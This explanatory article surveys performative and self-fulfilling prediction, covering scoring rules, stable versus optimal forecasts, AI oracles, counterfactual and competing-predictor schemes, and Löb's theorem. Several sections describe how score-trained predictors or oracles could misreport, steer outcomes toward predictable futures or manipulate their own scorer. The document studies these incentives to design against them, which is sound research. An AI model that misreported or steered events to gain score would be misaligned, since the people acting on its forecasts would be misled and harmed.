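The guarantee is much weaker when agents must learn the payoffs as they play. Any set of deterministic strategies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, because an agent may believe that departing from its strategy would be disastrous and never test that belief. The program that always takes $5 does so for a similar reason. A related problem affects agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use their self-model to predict what they will do afterwards. Elliot Catt and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead in this way, would approach ideal long-range planning for all reasonable sets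 of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a counterexample that works for any fixed number of steps.

### Evidence or influence?

Neither copy's choice causes the other's, and philosophers disagree about whether the link between them is a reason to cooperate. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action would bring about. The other copy will either cooperate or defect, and in both cases defecting earns one more point, so the agent should defect. According to evidential decision theory, the agent should choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would know that it was going to get 2 points instead of 1, so it should cooperate.

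Causal theorists object that an act isn't always worth doing just because it would be good news. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a liking for late nights, and late nights do no harm. Staying up would be a sign of the disease, but going to bed early wouldn't prevent it. A common reply is that someone who already knows she likes late nights learns nothing more about her genes from staying up. The copies have no similar evidence beforehand, because their shared reasoning isn't finished until they choose.

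Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential approach partly because it permits cooperation and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions. These are reasons to study the approach, but they don't show that it is the right way to choose. They also argue that an agent should expect others to resemble it, because a world with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, since one description covers both agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a standard prior favouring short descriptions never treats an agent and its environment as independent.

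This argument supports the agent's forecasts more than its choice. A causal theorist can agree that the other copy will probably do the same and still defect, expecting both to get 1. The theories also give the same forecast for the driver among ten thousand who reason alike, but they differ on whether she should choose as if she were deciding for all of them. Spohn argues for cooperation differently, using a theory that allows causal links between the agents' decision processes.

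The agents' behaviour alone can't show which kind of reasoning they use. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that learns only from its observations and assigns prior probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies each of its moves. Two such agents start to cooperate under the same condition on α as the embedded agents. Each comes to believe, wrongly, that its move causes the other's, and experience never corrects this belief because their moves always match.

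## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy reports

A self-confirming forecast is correct, but a forecaster paid for accuracy may earn more with an incorrect one. Suppose a fund pays an analyst to forecast whether shareholders will approve a merger, and publishes her figure. Some shareholders like to be on the winning side, so a higher forecast makes approval slightly more likely. If the published forecast is p, the probability of approval is f(p) = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8). The only correct forecast is 80%, but under one of the most common payment schemes, her expected pay is highest if she forecasts 90%.

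### Paying for honesty

A scoring rule determines a forecaster's reward from her forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting what she believes maximizes her expected reward, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected reward. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the event has probability q. A strictly proper rule has S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every p other than q.

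Some rules that look reasonable fail this test. Suppose the fund fined the analyst the distance between her forecast, p, and the outcome, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0. If she believed approval had a fixed 80% chance, her expected fine would be 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p, or 0.8 − 0.6p. This is lowest at p = 1, so she would report 100%.

Squaring the distance solves the problem. Under this quadratic score, also called the Brier score, the expected fine for reporting p when the probability is q is

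q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report affects only (p − q)², which is zero if she is honest. The remainder, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and zero for a certain one. Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Language models are trained with this score to predict text.

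### The gain from a wrong report

These guarantees assume that q stays the same whatever the forecaster says. When her forecast changes the outcome, q becomes f(p), and the expected fine is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The analyst can now reduce her fine by reporting more accurately or by making the vote easier to predict. Multiplied out, the merger's reaction function is f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. Substituting this gives an expected fine of 0.6p² − 1.08p + 0.64. Its slope, 1.2p − 1.08, is zero at p = 0.9.

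| Report | True chance of approval | Fine for inaccuracy | Fine for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.0064 | 0.1476 | 0.1540 |
| 100% | 84% | 0.0256 | 0.1344 | 0.1600 |

If she publishes 90%, she is wrong by eight points, but her penalty is smaller than if she had been right. Even a report of 100%, which is 16 points too high, brings a penalty no larger than that of the honest report.

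A small exaggeration pays because its cost is the square of a small number, while the gain in predictability grows in proportion to the exaggeration. For any smooth f, the slope of the expected fine is 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of f. Setting this to zero gives the misreport at the best-scoring forecast, unless that forecast is 0% or 100%:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5).

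For the analyst, this is 0.2 × 0.4, or eight points.

If the public's reaction is self-defeating, the slope is negative and the misreport goes the other way. The pollster whose reaction function was f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p has a correct forecast of 60%, but her best-scoring report is 57.5%. The lower figure encourages A's supporters to vote, which raises A's chance to 61.25% and makes the election slightly more predictable.

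### Stable and optimal predictions

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named these two kinds of solution in *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with the later survey. A prediction p is performatively stable if no other prediction r would score better on the outcomes p produces, so S(p, f(p)) ≥ S(r, f(p)). It is performatively optimal if no other prediction r would score better on the outcomes r produces than p does on the outcomes p produces, so S(p, f(p)) ≥ S(r, f(r)). Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the self-confirming ones. For the merger, 80% is stable and 90% is optimal.

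The paper applies the definitions to whole models, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will default. If the bank charges risky-looking borrowers higher interest, the larger payments make them more likely to default. In the paper's main example, a model forecasts two equally common kinds of case, one where the outcome is likely and one where it is unlikely. With numbers matching the merger, the stable model forecasts 80% for the first kind and 20% for the second, while the optimal model forecasts 90% and 10%. A model that maximised its score would therefore be overconfident in both directions.

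A problem can have an optimal prediction but no stable one. If the contrarian drivers reacted so strongly that a forecast of 50% or more always prevented a jam and a lower one always caused it, no forecast would be stable, but 50% would have the lowest expected fine, at 0.25. Stability is easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can test whether a model is stable using only the outcomes that the model produced. To show that it is optimal, she would have to know what every other model would have produced.

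The two solutions are close together if the population reacts weakly and the penalty rises steeply enough with the size of the error. They can also be as far apart as possible. Perdomo gives an example in which an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one percentage point below it for higher forecasts. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a figure very slightly above it is right on average, but her expected penalty is about 0.25, the worst available. Forecasting 0% makes the event almost impossible and forecasting 100% makes it almost certain, so the expected penalty for either is 0.01.

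Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them, and Kehrenberg and colleagues also think the optimal solution is usually more desirable. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable predictions because people can rely on an accurate report when making decisions, and because an AI system with no incentive to influence the world is likely to be safer.

The case for steering is weak when the score measures only accuracy. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating in order to help those at risk. Under the quadratic score, a system that made a student certain to drop out would score as well as one that made her certain to graduate. A district that wants to change outcomes could reward graduation directly, as Perdomo notes, but then it would no longer be rewarding accuracy.

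### How large the misreport can be

The merger example is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule and a randomly drawn smooth reaction function, the probability that a best-scoring report is also a fixed point is zero. The theorem excludes reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero. The formula for the quadratic score shows why the result holds. At a fixed point, p − f(p) is zero, so the report can score best only if, by coincidence, the forecast is exactly 50% or the public doesn't react to small changes in it.

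Their bound on the misreport holds for other scoring rules too. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p. For a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring report satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p),

where G′ is the slope of G and G″ its curvature. The slope measures how much the forecaster gains if the event becomes more likely, and the curvature measures how severely the rule punishes a misreport. For the quadratic score, the ratio G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the misreport is at most half the influence strength L. If L is below 1, the report is also within L / (2(1 − L)) of the fixed point. With L at 0.2, these limits are 10 and 12.5 points, and the analyst's actual figures are 8 and 10.

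The logarithmic score has a tighter limit of about 0.22 × L. Under that score, the analyst would publish about 85.5%, and the true chance would be about 81%.

A rule with a smaller ratio G′/G″ would allow less misreporting. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential rule can make the error as small as one likes. In one version, G(p) is e^(Kp), and the fund chooses K. The rule pays e^(Kp)(1 + K(1 − p)) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1 − Kp) if it doesn't. The ratio is then 1/K everywhere, so the misreport is at most L/K. With K at 20, the analyst would publish 81.25% and the true chance would be 80.25%.

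The drawback is that the penalties for the same error become extremely uneven. With K at 20, overstating the probability by one percentage point lowers the forecaster's expected score about 22,000 times more when the true probability is 75% than when it is 25%. A fund could hardly pay an analyst on such a scale, and an AI system trained this way might learn little about events with lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

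With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given L. Suppose shareholders can approve, reject or postpone the merger. The possible forecasts then form a triangle, and an honest forecaster's expected score varies across it. She can change her forecast along a curve where this score stays the same, and the public may react by moving the true probabilities toward points where the score is higher. With only two outcomes, the possible forecasts form a line, so there is no such curve to move along.

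This result leaves open the possibility of a rule much better than the quadratic score. When L is small, the proof shows only that some error of about 0.013 × L is unavoidable, whereas the quadratic score guarantees an error of at most 0.82 × L with three outcomes. Both figures measure the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic score. They drew 1,000 linear reaction functions at random and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them. They stopped the other 52 calculations after two minutes. The average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. A quarter of the reports were off by more than 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was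 far from an even split among the five outcomes, and this mattered slightly more than the strength of the influence.

The simulated forecasters had a great deal of influence. The published averages imply a mean L of about 0.56, four times the rough figure of 0.14 that Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment on policy support suggests. A typical pollster's errors would probably be much smaller.

### Learning from outcomes

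Many training methods adjust a predictor to outcomes that have already happened, instead of having it search for the best-scoring report. These methods tend to lead to the honest forecast even under an ordinary scoring rule.

Repeated retraining is the simplest example. The developer deploys a model, collects the outcomes, fits a new model to them and deploys that one. If the deployed model forecasts p, the outcome occurs with probability f(p), so with a strictly proper scoring rule and enough data, the best-fitting new model forecasts f(p). Retraining therefore amounts to repeatedly correcting a forecast, which leads to 80% in the merger example.

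For whole models, *Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the population reacts weakly enough. Each condition matters. For example, if the loss is a straight line, the best fit to any data lies at one end of the permitted range, and even a very weak reaction can make retraining jump between the two ends forever.

Most machine learning models learn by gradient descent, which changes a model in small steps that reduce its loss. The slope of the analyst's expected fine had two parts, 2(p − f(p)) and f′(p)(1 − 2p). At 80%, the first part is zero and the second is −0.12, so someone who knew the whole slope would raise the forecast. But a training program receives only the outcome y and treats it as a fixed number. It calculates the slope of (p − y)², which is 2(p − y) and averages 2(p − f(p)). This leaves out the effect of the forecast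 on the outcome, so training settles at 80%.

Programmers can also impose this omission with a "stopped gradient", an instruction to treat some quantity as constant when calculating a slope. This is useful when a system contains its own model of how people will react and could otherwise calculate the missing part of the slope.

A third approach uses the theory of no-regret learning, which compares a forecaster's total score with the score she could have achieved. Whether minimizing regret leads to honest forecasts depends on the rival she is compared with. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rival who knows the true probabilities and faces the same outcomes. The forecaster's average regret then vanishes exactly when her forecasts become accurate, in the sense that the average penalty for her errors falls to zero. Other researchers use a rival whose forecasts would have produced different outcomes.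 To avoid regret by this measure, the forecaster has to learn the performatively optimal forecast.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, February 2026) extends stability results to populations that react to predictions in any way at all. The proof covers learners whose average regret vanishes when the outcomes are held fixed. If such a learner produces a series of models, choosing one of them at random each time is approximately stable, meaning that no single alternative model would have done noticeably better on the resulting data. The approximation improves as the series gets longer. The reaction doesn't have to be continuous, which is useful because institutions often act on thresholds. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the true chance jumps at that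 point.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem guarantees a stable mixture of forecasts, which is a weaker guarantee than a single self-confirming forecast. For example, suppose a traffic service makes forecasts for the drivers who do the opposite of the forecast. It starts by forecasting a jam with certainty, and then always forecasts the share of past days that had one. Its forecasts are 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and so on, approaching 50%, and there is a jam every second day. Hardly any fixed forecast would have done better on those days. But each day's forecast is still about 50 points from the outcome, because the drivers always either avoid the road or fill it.

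The mixture also avoids a computational problem. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that, when influence is strong, finding a single stable model with many parameters belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method. For one yes-or-no forecast with a known, continuous reaction function, repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts is enough to find a stable one.

A model can be stable on test data but not in the wider population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a navigation company that tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers' reactions make the predictions come true, but the wider population's make them false. The paper's bounds on this error become weaker as more people react, so developers get less reliable information about a population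 from a model that changes it a great deal.

### How influence can return

A developer who trains a model on past outcomes may still end up with one that optimises through its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues identify several ways this could happen:

- Reinforcement learning tries different forecasts and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. If the fund tried both 80% and 90% on many similar mergers, 90% would receive the lower average fine, and training would favour it.
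- A system can learn the average score that follows each possible forecast and then choose the best. These averages include the effect of the forecast on the outcome.
- Some newer methods deliberately estimate how predictions change the data and include that effect in the slope.
- A developer may automatically compare many learning algorithms and keep the one with the highest total score. Even if each algorithm ignores its influence when it calculates a slope, the comparison favours any that happen to steer outcomes.
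- A model can behave as intended in training but have learned a different goal, such as getting a high score by any means, which affects its forecasts only in new situations.

Choosing models by hand has the same effect as the automatic comparison. If a company keeps whichever forecasting model has the best record, it rewards models that make events more predictable, even if nobody intended this.

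In a case like the merger, the incentive is hard to detect from scores alone. The two reports differ by only 0.006 in expected fine, while individual fines range from 0.01 to 0.81. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 17,000 votes with each report. A human analyst would be unlikely to notice it, but an AI system that makes millions of similar forecasts might learn to favor the report with the lower expected fine. Oesterheld and colleagues derive these routes from how the training methods work. Their simulations calculated the best reports directly and didn't train a model, so they don't show how often a real system would follow any of these routes.

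### Choosing beliefs for their accuracy

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about beliefs. Many hold that a rational person's degrees of belief should be as accurate as possible, and measure accuracy with proper scoring rules. In 2013 Hilary Greaves questioned this approach with cases in which beliefs affect the facts.

In one of her cases, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that the first child is there. If she is certain of what she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and the best she can do is believe that. Her expected squared error is then 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. She is then wrong only about the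 child she can see, so her squared error is 1. A rule of maximising total accuracy would therefore require her to deny that this child is there.

The example depends on accepting an error in one belief to gain accuracy in ten others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that score and honesty can conflict even with a single proposition, but their result concerns reports rather than beliefs. The merger analyst can publish 90% while privately believing 82%, but she couldn't believe 90% while knowing that this belief would make the true chance 82%.

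Caie proposed judging each degree of belief by how accurate it would be if someone held it. This proposal, which Campbell-Moore rejected, applies performative optimality to beliefs.

Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein replied to Greaves in 2019 by separating beliefs from the act of adopting them. People act to change the world, but the purpose of a belief is to fit the world as it is. Adopting a false belief could therefore be useful to Emily without making the belief rational. On their view, epistemology should hold the facts fixed when comparing beliefs, much as a test of stability does when comparing forecasts.

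Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar connection with decision theory. An agent that follows evidential decision theory will report the performative optimum. An agent that follows causal decision theory can end up at a fixed point, provided it assumes that its forecast causes its score but not the outcome. This is a strange assumption for the merger analyst, whose published figure causes some shareholders to change their votes.

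Holding the facts fixed also leaves some cases unsettled. In another of Greaves's examples, a man about to jump across a chasm has a chance of success equal to his confidence, so every degree of confidence is accurate. No degree of confidence is accurate for the probabilistic liar.

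## Which self-confirming forecast is chosen

Accuracy can't settle which forecast of a bank run the newspaper publishes, because 10%, 60% and 90% all come true.

### Starting point, search and score

Repeated correction leads to 10% if the starting forecast is below 60% and to 90% if it is above. So if a forecaster starts each day from the previous day's figure, one alarming forecast could keep the bank in trouble long after the original cause has passed. If she instead searches by repeatedly splitting the range of possible forecasts, the result depends on which forecast she tests first. Testing 50% first leads her to 10%, while testing 70% first leads her to 90%.

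A forecaster who compares expected scores has a reason to prefer some fixed points to others. Under the quadratic score, an accurate forecast of q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q). The penalty is 0.24 for a 60% chance of a run and 0.09 for either a 10% or a 90% chance, so the forecaster has a reason to avoid 60% but no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. If the calm forecast were 15% instead of 10%, its expected penalty would be 0.1275, and the forecaster would expect to score better by announcing a 90% chance of a run.

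The tie also disappears if she is willing to publish a figure that is slightly wrong.

| Report | True chance of a run | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best report is 100%, because forecasting a certain bank run brings the real chance of a run closer to 100% than forecasting no run brings it to 0%. A newspaper that trained its AI to maximise this score would therefore reward it for making a bank run more likely.

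Safety researchers call an AI system that only answers questions an "oracle" (unrelated to the reflective oracles of logic). On the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out that a trusted oracle could make share prices rise by forecasting a rise, or fall by forecasting a fall. To choose the better forecast, it would need to know what people value, a problem designers had hoped to avoid by building an oracle. If it chose by expected accuracy, it would favour predictable futures, and the most predictable ones may be those in which everyone is dead. The warning is about systems with far more influence than a newspaper, but the incentive is the same.

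*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for this bias. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, and ask which experiment they will run next. They would then ask again, but say that they will ignore the answer. A preference for simple experiments in the first case would be a warning sign, although a model might also predict simple experiments because people are more likely to carry them out.

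### The Predict-O-Matic

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), characters discuss whether a machine trained to make accurate predictions would make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer argues that the machine's prediction isn't separate from the event it predicts, so the probability of the event given the prediction is like the probability of the event given itself, which is always 100%.

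John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, objected that the machine has no access to its prediction until it has finished computing it. On this view, its model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that device like any other object. Demski replied in the comments that the machine could still make good estimates of its own output.

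Demski also distinguished two ways of reaching a fixed point. If a machine searches for forecasts that will come true, its design must include a way to choose between them, even if only at random. A machine that doesn't search may still reach one gradually. Suppose a man often asks it what he is going to do, and tends to do what it predicts. His behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next predictions reinforce that pattern until they reach a fixed point.

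This depends on the machine continuing to learn from outcomes it has affected. Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that such training would favour a machine that finds fixed points. He agreed with Maxwell that the effect would probably not appear if developers trained the machine only on data it couldn't influence and then stopped.

A month later, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described another route to self-fulfilling forecasts. He assumed that the machine believes some predictor is always right and revises its forecast until its parts are consistent. The machine needs no self-knowledge or reward for influence. Suppose machine A forecasts the bank's future and believes the newspaper's machine, B, never makes mistakes. In A's first draft, B announces 30%. The chance of a run would then be 24.6%, which would make B wrong, so A changes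 B's announcement to 24.6%. That lowers the chance again, and A keeps revising until it reaches 10%.

Maxwell later conceded that this wouldn't always happen, because a change that makes one part of a forecast more plausible can make another part less so. He still expected a good search method to tend towards fixed points, since they are among the most plausible forecasts.

An interrupted regress can have the same effect. Maxwell imagined a machine that simulates itself simulating itself, until a simulation deep in the chain runs out of computing power and crashes. The simulation one level up forecasts a world in which the predictor has crashed. The next one up forecasts how people would react to that forecast, and so on back to the top. Each level makes one more correction, so a long chain ends near a fixed point if the corrections converge.

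A machine's belief about how a predictor chooses can make itself true. One commenter imagined a machine that believes the box on its user's desk always makes the self-fulfilling prophecy that leads to the most paper clips. When the user asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a century, the machine reasons that the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling figure, because people who distrust digital storage use more paper. Since the machine is itself the box, it gives that figure. The user then neglects his digital records, and the forecast comes true. The machine's experience therefore only confirms the arbitrary belief that selected the outcome.

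### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Maxwell suggested asking the machine what would happen if people ignored its predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) had already designed a reward for such answers in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. With a small probability, the oracle's answer stays hidden, and an automatic system later scores it against the outcome using a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

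The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when no one reads its answer. The answer then can't affect the outcome, so the usual guarantee of a proper scoring rule holds, and the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if the answer stays hidden. It has only one best forecast, with no fixed points to choose between. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing in a causal diagram, where the world in which people read the answer has no path to the oracle's reward. The guarantee fails if the oracle can manipulate the automatic system that scores it.

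Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, the companies made 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If investors saw it, each company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For one company, the correct hidden forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The self-confirming forecast for that company is 10.5.

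The method also produces training examples slowly and withholds answers from users. If the system hides 1% of answers, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples, and its users must do without those 1,000 answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which answers disappear only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. Users would then lose no answers, but they would depend on the quality of that imagined world.

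Users could undo the protection by putting a hidden question to a second oracle, because the outcome might then depend on the second answer. Rubi and Johannes describe a similar problem with two companies that each have such an oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but allows for the other's, so the two can reach a fixed point together. They think only fixed points can result, but if f(p) = 1 − p, one oracle could report 70% and the other 30%, and each would be right about a world in which people read only the other's forecast.

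Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who reads it knows that it didn't stay hidden. The energy agency deciding whether to warn of a petrol shortage would get a forecast of 30% from such an oracle, but publishing that figure would lower the chance to 28%. The objection is serious for readers who need to know what will happen, but less so for a warning, which is meant to show what will happen if nobody responds. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove self-defeating.

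### A forecast for each action

Readers can instead ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the reader's action, it can't affect the outcome once the reader has fixed the action. The energy agency used this method to make its own decision, but a new problem arises when one agent makes the forecast and another makes the decision.

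*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right for these patients, because a forecast of 70% or lower leads to a 90% chance of death, and a higher one leads to a 20% chance. Gradient descent would make the forecast swing back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximised its score would report exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

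Suppose the hospital asks for two forecasts and chooses the treatment with the lower predicted mortality. It can check only the forecast for the treatment it provides.

| Forecast with extra care | Forecast without | Hospital's choice | True chance of death | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | Extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 90% | No extra care | 90% | 0.09 |

The second predictor receives the smaller penalty because deaths are easier to predict at a 90% rate than at a 20% rate. The hospital never discovers that the forecast is false because it never provides the extra care.

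Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single predictor does best by being honest. In their example, one action has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. Under the logarithmic score, an honest predictor's expected score is −0.69. If the predictor instead reports 20% for the better action, the decision maker takes the worse one, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

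There are ways around the theorem, but they have drawbacks. The hospital could choose treatments at random, with some chance of each, but it would then sometimes withhold care that it believed would save lives. It could reward the predictor for patients' survival rather than for accuracy. This is feasible when survival is all that matters, but difficult when people can't fully specify what they want.

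Even an honest conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* considers a market in which people bet on Tesla's share price and get their money back unless the company fires Elon Musk. If the board would fire him only after bad news, the market could forecast a low price even if firing him would help.

### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. The hospital judges each treatment by the most favourable forecast that any predictor gives for it.

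Suppose both predictors falsely report a 95% chance of death with extra care. The hospital withholds it, and since their forecasts are equally accurate, both get zero. Either could do better by reporting the true chance, 20%. The hospital would then provide the care, and the honest predictor would expect a penalty of 0.16 against the other's 0.7225, for a net reward of 0.5625. Steering the hospital towards predictable deaths doesn't help either predictor, because it improves both scores equally and the improvements cancel.

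Hudson proves that it is an equilibrium for all the predictors to be honest, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she would have chosen if she knew the true probabilities. The predictors have a strict incentive to be honest only about that action, so their other forecasts may be wrong. Hudson also shows that any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike must be zero-sum to achieve this result, so a developer is unlikely to choose a suitable rule by accident.

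The main theorem assumes that all the predictors have the same information and that the list of actions is detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant she will enjoy most, a predictor could still influence what she orders there, for instance by forecasting a poor meal so that she chooses something cheap.

In Hudson's experiments, an artificial decision maker chose among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes, and was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts. The training deliberately let models benefit from their influence on the choice. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving.

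A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced steering faster and by more than training that removed the reward for it. Competition between identical forecasts worked about as well as removing the reward. These results suggest that the method can work when predictors disagree a little, but Hudson has not yet tested it on real decisions.

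### A range instead of a single figure

Heitzig's June 2026 proposal removes the oracle's choice between fixed points but not the forecast's influence. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, such as "10% to 30%", and a rule chosen in advance determines which set.

Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the oracle announces the set C. If C is empty, the oracle has declined to answer, and f(C) is the baseline chance. Someone who hears "10% to 30%" may settle on 20%, or on 10% to 15%, and act on that. Heitzig therefore defines F(C) as the set of all chances that could result from people acting on any subset of C, including the empty set. If F(C) = C, the answer stays true whichever part of it people act on, and every chance it includes could come about. The oracle must report the smallest set with this property, called the least fixed point of F.

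The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a set exists. It requires F to be monotone, meaning that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). The proof is short:

1. Call a set "closed under F" if F(C) lies inside C. The full range from 0 to 1 is one example. Let M contain the probabilities that belong to every such set.
2. M lies inside each of these sets C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), and therefore inside C. Since this holds for all of them, F(M) lies inside M.
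3. Applying F again, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). So F(M) is closed under F too, and M lies inside it.
4. Therefore F(M) = M. Every other fixed point is closed under F, so it contains M.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem requires monotonicity instead of the continuity required by Brouwer's theorem, and it also identifies a particular fixed point. Heitzig's F is always monotone, even if the public does the opposite of what it hears, because a larger set contains every part of a smaller one.

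The oracle's answer is easy to calculate under a stronger assumption about the public. Suppose the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, the chance of the event varies continuously with a single published figure and never falls as the figure rises, and announcing a range never produces a stronger reaction than announcing one of the figures in it. The answer then runs from the baseline, which is the chance of the event when the oracle says nothing, to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. If the baseline chance of a run on the bank is 30%, the oracle reports 10% to 30%. If it is 65%, the oracle reports 65% to 90%. The oracle has no choice to make, but the baseline still determines whether its answer is reassuring or alarming.

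A wide range can fail to give readers the guidance they want. A depositor who would withdraw her money at 20% learns little from "10% to 30%". The range can be wide even if there is only one correct forecast. If voters react to a range no more strongly than to the figures in it, the pollster with a baseline of 70% and a fixed point of 60% would have to report 55% to 70%. For drivers who avoid a road at a forecast of 50% or more, no single figure would be correct. The same method would typically give them a range of 10% to 90%, which is correct but of little use.

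Publishing a wide range can also change the outcome. Heitzig describes a startup with self-confirming forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90%, and a 40% chance of success if the oracle publishes no forecast. The smallest self-consistent set covers 10% to about 26%, with scattered points up to 40%, and leaves out 80% and 90%. A more even-handed version must include all three self-confirming forecasts, so it gives a range of 10% to 90%. The ambiguity of this range unsettles the founder, and the startup ends up with about a 41% chance of success, which matches none of the self-confirming forecasts.

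To calculate any of these ranges, the oracle must estimate how people would react to many answers it will never announce. Heitzig proposes having one program predict those reactions and a separate program search for the least fixed point, so that developers could train the first on accuracy alone. But outcomes can only show whether the prediction for the announced answer was accurate. Errors in the other predictions could shift the range without anyone noticing, and a system that could bias those predictions would regain some of the choice that the rule was meant to remove.

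## Where Löb's theorem and optimising predictors agree and differ

The analogy between Löb's theorem and self-fulfilling prediction holds in two respects and fails in most others. Some writers apply the theorem to such predictions by replacing "provable" with "predicted" and "true" with "happens". Then □x → x, or "if x is provable, then x", becomes "if I predict x, x will happen", and the theorem seems to show that anyone who accepts this must predict x. But self-fulfilling predictions can leave a choice that Löb's theorem never does. A newspaper could correctly forecast either calm or a run at the same bank, so something other than accuracy has to decide which it forecasts.

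Löb's proof and the analyst forecasting the bill both avoid a regress, the proof by using a sentence that refers to itself and the analyst by solving for the fixed point.

With both Löb's theorem and optimising predictors, acting on a belief can make it true. For example, a program rings a bell because it has found a proof that it will, and depositors empty a sound bank because they have read a prediction that it will fail.

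### An event that happens if someone believes it

Suppose a program rings a bell if and only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the bell rings. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the bell rings, so the program finds a proof and rings it.

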